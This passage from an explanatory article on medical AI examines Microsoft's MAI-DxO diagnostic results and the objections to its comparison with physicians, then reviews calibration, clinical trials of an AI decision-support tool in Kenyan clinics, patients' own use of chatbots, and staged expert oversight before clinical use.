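| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The physicians saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the models were scored on all 304. This probably does not exaggerate the models' lead, because the models tended to do better on the 56 cases than on the full set. Most of the 56 appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the results.

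On a limited budget, MAI-DxO cut o3's costs by about 70% but raised its accuracy by only 1.3 points, or about four cases. Even without a budget limit, the accuracy gain over o3 alone was not statistically significant. It became significant only when several panels worked in parallel and another panel chose the final diagnosis. o3 therefore accounts for most of the gap between MAI-DxO and the physicians. Yesil (2026) likewise concludes in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases* that most of the performance comes from the underlying models.

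The panel helped weaker models more. Across models from several companies, it raised accuracy by an average of 11 points.

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser before ordering anything and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

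King and Nori announced higher accuracy and lower costs than physicians. Both claims hold for the limited-budget version, which cost about a fifth less than the physicians. The version that achieved the headline 85.5% accuracy cost more than twice as much as the physicians.

### Objections to the comparison

*Science* published a later version of the study on 22 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). Some of the new results in this version are relevant to the main objections to the 2025 paper.

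The physicians in the first study worked without books, colleagues or search engines. Nori and colleagues explain that the cases are online, so a search could have turned up the answer. That is a good reason for the rule, but the rule means the physicians' 20% score does not measure how doctors normally perform. The physicians also averaged under 12 minutes per case and had been asked to complete as many cases as they could.

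The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that generalists in the *Science* study scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and web searches, while MAI-DxO scored 83%. References helped the doctors considerably but closed only about a quarter of the gap with MAI-DxO.

All the physicians in the first study were generalists, and 박's article relays TechCrunch's objection that specialists or teams would handle such cases in a real hospital. Nori and colleagues accept that generalists might refer these patients, but argue that no single doctor could master the full range of cases. They ask whether AI should be compared with individual doctors or with whole hospital teams. The team is the more useful comparison for a patient who can reach a hospital with specialists, but the published results do not include that comparison.

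Another objection concerns the choice of cases. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* asks whether the system finds rare diseases ("zebras" in medical slang) without recognising common ones ("horses"). Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of their 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so they could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in someone who had none. A system that always looks for something rare might do well on SDBench but order many needless tests in an ordinary clinic.

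The *Science* study added a set of emergency department cases. According to 박, MAI-DxO scored 80% on these and doctors scored 47%. This gap is much smaller than the one on the NEJM cases. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that the orchestrator added little in emergencies. These cases are closer to everyday hospital work, but if they all come from admitted patients, as the Korean report suggests, they leave out most people with minor complaints.

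Language models also supply information from the patient's record and grade the diagnosis. Physicians reviewed 508 responses from the Gatekeeper, the model that supplies the information. They flagged eight as possible problems but decided after discussion that none had given away the diagnosis.

To check the Judge, Microsoft's own physicians graded 56 diagnoses from MAI-DxO and 56 from humans. They disagreed with the Judge on only five of the 112, and in four of those they thought the Judge had been too strict. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.70 for MAI-DxO's diagnoses and 0.87 for the human ones. The Judge and MAI-DxO both run on o3, which could bias the Judge in MAI-DxO's favour, but this small check gives no sign that a lenient Judge produced the large gap.

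The costs are less certain. Nori and colleagues call them first-order approximations because prices vary between hospitals and countries and the totals omit expenses such as travel and the time doctors spend writing reports. The same prices apply to everyone, so the relative savings are more reliable than the dollar amounts.

### Release and newer interactive tests

Microsoft plans to give researchers SDBench's evaluation code and cost estimator, according to 박. Independent researchers have already tested the MAI-DxO design in a different simulated clinic. *GraphDx* (2026) compares it with a newer system, using DeepSeek-V3, Kimi-K2 and Llama 3.3, but does not replicate the SDBench scores.

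Other interactive tests suggest that a correct final diagnosis can overstate a model's competence. *KlinikeBench* (2026) tested 31 models on tasks with simulated patients and clinical tools, 333 in all. The highest diagnostic accuracy was 90.7%, but the best score was only 29.4% when a model also had to ask every essential question and take every required clinical action. This standard is strict, since one missed question means failure, and doctors might also score well below their diagnostic accuracy. Still, failing to ask about an allergy or a current medicine could harm a patient even when the diagnosis is right.

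In a study by Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues, models were good at naming the final diagnosis but worse at listing the diseases a doctor should consider along the way, according to HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026). SDBench would mostly miss this weakness because it scores only the final diagnosis and the cost of reaching it.

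## What should come before clinical use

A model can name the right disease and still miss an allergy, so diagnostic scores aren't enough to decide when doctors should start using one. Nori and colleagues gave their reasons for caution in the "From Benchmarks to Real World" section of the GPT-4 study and added conditions for clinical use in later work.

### The argument for caution

An older kind of medical AI does one job, such as predicting which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each patient either develops sepsis or does not, so researchers can count the model's mistakes, overall and in particular settings. Nori and colleagues write that no comparable error rates existed for language models, which can answer almost any question in almost any form. Language models' answers can also change with the wording of the prompt or when the developer updates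 the model.

The errors are also hard to spot. A model may invent a fact, leave out an important one or rank the possible diagnoses badly. Because it writes fluently and mixes false statements with true ones, readers have few clues about which to doubt and may come to rely on it too much. Bias is even harder to catch, because one biased answer can look reasonable until someone compares answers across many patients. The training text reflects unequal care by race, gender and income, and Nori and colleagues say that researchers had a poor understanding of how models pass this on.

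They therefore urged "extreme caution" in high-stakes uses and wanted professionals to verify model output. They expected models to be useful in lower-stakes work with expert oversight.

The argument is that nobody knew how often models went wrong, or where. It does not assume that models make more mistakes than doctors. The main counterargument is that waiting also harms patients, especially those who have no doctor or whose doctor misses the diagnosis. Nori and colleagues accept part of this, since they suggest that models could support care in under-served regions.

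In the Medprompt paper, Nori and colleagues warn that better prompting may reduce a model's false statements but make the remaining ones harder to detect. A more accurate model could therefore be less safe. To use invented numbers, suppose a model makes ten errors and a reviewer catches eight, so two reach patients. If a better prompt halves the errors but the reviewer catches only two of the five, three reach patients.

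### Models that people can inspect

Nori's earlier work on InterpretML offers another way to find errors, by looking inside the model. Rich Caruana, who worked with Nori on the library, gave a well-known example in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). Models trained on hospital records learned that asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The pattern was real, but only because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment improved their chances. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home could have denied them that treatment.

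An accuracy test would not have exposed this flaw, because the test patients had received the same extra care. Caruana and colleagues could see it because their model showed the effect of each factor separately, so an expert could find the effect for asthma and correct it. InterpretML includes a model of this type.

Nobody can inspect a large language model in this way, and there was even less to examine in o1-preview than in GPT-4. OpenAI hid o1-preview's chain of thought, so Nori and colleagues could not report its reasoning. Seeing that text would help a doctor spot a false assumption, but it would still be weaker evidence than the asthma effect, because a model's written reasoning may not match how it reached the answer.

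### Calibration

Doctors could use a fallible model more safely if each answer came with an estimate of how likely it was to be wrong. These estimates must be well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers rated 80% likely to be correct should be correct.

Nori and colleagues tested calibration on the official USMLE practice questions. They grouped answers by the probability the model gave its chosen option, then checked how many in each group were correct. When GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96, 93% of its answers were correct. At a similar probability, only 55% of GPT-3.5's answers were correct.

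A calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a treatment brings 10 units of benefit to a patient who has a disease and 40 units of harm to one who does not. If *p* is the probability of disease, the expected benefit is 10*p* − 40(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 0.8. A doctor who is told that *p* is 0.96 would treat. If the true probability is 0.93, treating is still the right decision, with an expected benefit of 6.5 units. If it is 0.55, treating causes an expected net harm of 12.5 units.

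The test covers only multiple-choice answers, where the model can score each option. A written answer has no fixed list of options. The same diagnosis can be worded in many ways, and one paragraph may contain several claims, some true and some false. Nori and colleagues call calibration for longer text an open area of research. Doctors therefore cannot use the GPT-4 result to judge how far to trust a treatment plan the model has written.

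### The cost of safety training

OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to predict text and then used human feedback to make it follow instructions and avoid harmful output. Nori and colleagues compared the public version with the base model, which had only the first stage of training. They summarise the base model's advantage as 3–5%, but the gap varied between tests. On MedQA, with five examples in the prompt, the base model scored 86.1% and the public version 81.4%. The gap reached 6.7 points on a five-option version of MedQA, while the public version led by 1.1 points in one test of professional medicine.

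Nori and colleagues conclude that training for safety and instruction-following can affect medical performance. They suggest developers might reduce the loss by refining this training or by fine-tuning with medical data or expert knowledge. OpenAI had found no such loss on the exams it tested.

The result does not mean that the base model would be better in a clinic. A multiple-choice exam does not reward avoiding dangerous recommendations, which was one aim of the second stage. The comparison also cannot separate the effects of safety training and training to follow instructions, because OpenAI did both together.

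### From expert oversight to regulatory review

As the models improved, the conditions for clinical use became more demanding, and much of the burden moved from the doctor who checks an answer to the company that wants to sell the system. In 2023, Nori and colleagues relied mainly on experts to check the output. In 2024, in a post about the o1-preview research, Microsoft called studies in "realistic clinical settings" essential but acknowledged that clinical trials are much harder to run than benchmarks. In 2025, King and Nori wrote that MAI-DxO would be approved only after "rigorous safety testing, clinical validation, and regulatory reviews". They said Microsoft was working with health organisations to test it.

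The title of King and Nori's post, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, is hard to reconcile with this caution. They open with MAI-DxO's accuracy, which was more than four times that of the physicians, and claim that AI can exceed any individual physician in many aspects of clinical reasoning. They don't mention the limits of that comparison, or the need to test the system on everyday illnesses, until later. A reader who stopped early could easily think the system was nearly ready for patients.

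A more generous reading is that the title names a goal and the post describes the work still to do. King and Nori call the research "just the first step", state that the system is not approved for clinical use, and say that AI will complement doctors. These caveats are specific and consistent with the earlier papers.

The generous reading fits the text of the post, but the title goes further than the post's evidence supports. The phrase appeared again in March 2026 in the launch post for Copilot Health, where it helped promote a consumer product as well as research.

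### A comparison with physicians on real cases

Another research group dropped a similar word, "superhuman", from its title. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues' 2024 preprint was called *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, but the title of the version in *Science* begins with "Performance". Eric Horvitz is a co-author, though Nori is not.

The published version of *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with written cases and one with emergency department records. In one experiment, o1-preview's median score on questions about how to manage five patients was 89%, compared with 34% for physicians using conventional resources and 41% for physicians using GPT-4.

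For the emergency experiment, the team took 76 randomly selected patients from a Boston hospital. OpenAI's o1, the full successor to o1-preview, and two attending physicians suggested diagnoses from the written record at three stages. Two other physicians graded the suggestions without knowing where they came from. The table shows how often each list included the exact diagnosis or a very close one:

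| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to hospital | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available, but even then it was only nine cases ahead of the better physician. The cases came from real, untidy records, which makes them better evidence of practical skill than exam questions. However, the experiment did not test decisions about who needs treatment first and who can go home, which emergency doctors often have to make. In a separate test on teaching cases, o1-preview was not significantly better than physicians at listing the dangerous diagnoses a doctor must not miss.

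Brodeur and colleagues call the emergency experiment a proof of concept and say there is an urgent need for prospective trials, which would follow patients as doctors use the technology.

### Two studies in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has run studies of this kind. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit. Green means no concern, yellow offers advice, and red requires the clinician to read a warning before continuing. The clinician still makes every decision. Penda adapted the general-purpose model through prompts that included worked examples and local guidelines, without fine-tuning it.

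Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared clinicians who had the tool with colleagues in the same 15 clinics who did not. Penda had assigned the clinicians to the two groups at random. The abstract gives a total of 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing who had used the tool.

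Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference was not statistically significant.

OpenAI funded the study, helped analyse it and selected the physicians who rated the records. Those physicians saw only what clinicians had written down. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the apparent improvement in care may have been better documentation. Errors in taking a patient's history fell the most, by 32%, which would fit this explanation.

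A later trial at Penda, funded by the Gates Foundation, used patients' health as the main outcome. For *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others.

After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The adjustment mattered because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics, one of which contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and only 401 to the other. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted result ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

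The tool improved the notes, and experts more often judged the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. Better decisions may make little difference to patients who would have recovered anyway. NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) says researchers might need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest effects on hospital admissions or deaths. The trial found no sign that the tool caused harm, but was too small to rule out rare injuries.

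The Penda study also measured some of the error rates that Nori and colleagues had found missing in 2023. Experts reviewed 1,000 responses that had triggered red alerts and judged 91.8% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. These figures apply to one version of GPT-4o with Penda's prompts, so a hospital using another system would need to measure its own error rates.

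### Patients who do not wait for approval

Many people already use AI for health questions without an expert to check the answers. King and Nori report more than 50 million health-related sessions a day across Microsoft's consumer products, including Bing and Copilot. Some of these are simple searches, such as looking for a nearby clinic, rather than requests for medical advice. Even so, requiring an expert to review each answer cannot protect people who ask a chatbot at home.

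An Oxford-led trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, tested how well the public does with such help. The researchers gave 1,298 people medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what they should do. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used any sources they liked.

The models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on their own, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. These users did no better than the control group at identifying conditions or at choosing what to do, such as whether to call an ambulance. They often left out important details or failed to act on a correct suggestion. Newer models might do better, and the participants were not actually ill. But the trial shows that testing a model alone can greatly overstate how much it helps the public.

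With access to a user's medical records, Copilot Health could find details that the user forgets to mention, but the user must still understand the answer and decide what to do. Microsoft would need to test the product with members of the public to show that it helps them, because MAI-DxO's diagnostic scores don't measure this.

### Whether expert oversight works

Having an expert check the answer is no safeguard if the expert simply accepts it. At Penda, the more obvious problem was that clinicians ignored good advice. In the randomised trial they fully followed only 19.5% of the red-alert responses that experts reviewed, and did not follow 23.2% at all. The experts considered 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified. Most of the advice was sound, so many of these clinicians had probably relied on the tool too little.

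Korom and colleagues describe the same problem in the earlier study. During the first month, clinicians with the tool left serious warnings unresolved almost as often as those who could not see them. Penda then added coaching and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers, which substantially reduced unresolved warnings. These measures make the tool more useful when it is right, but could encourage clinicians to accept its mistakes. Agweyu and colleagues warn that long-term reliance might erode clinicians' skills, which would make it harder for them to notice an error.

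Oversight could be loosened in stages instead of requiring permanent review of every answer. For example, if an AI system prescribed only acne creams, a physician might approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review its decisions after the fact until the 500th patient, and then check only a weekly sample.

Such a plan would follow the principle of starting with lower-stakes work, but the early stages could reveal only fairly common errors. If physicians found no mistakes in the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 patients without a mistake, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. That error rate may be acceptable for acne creams, but a system that diagnoses rare diseases would need many more cases under full review because each disease appears so rarely.
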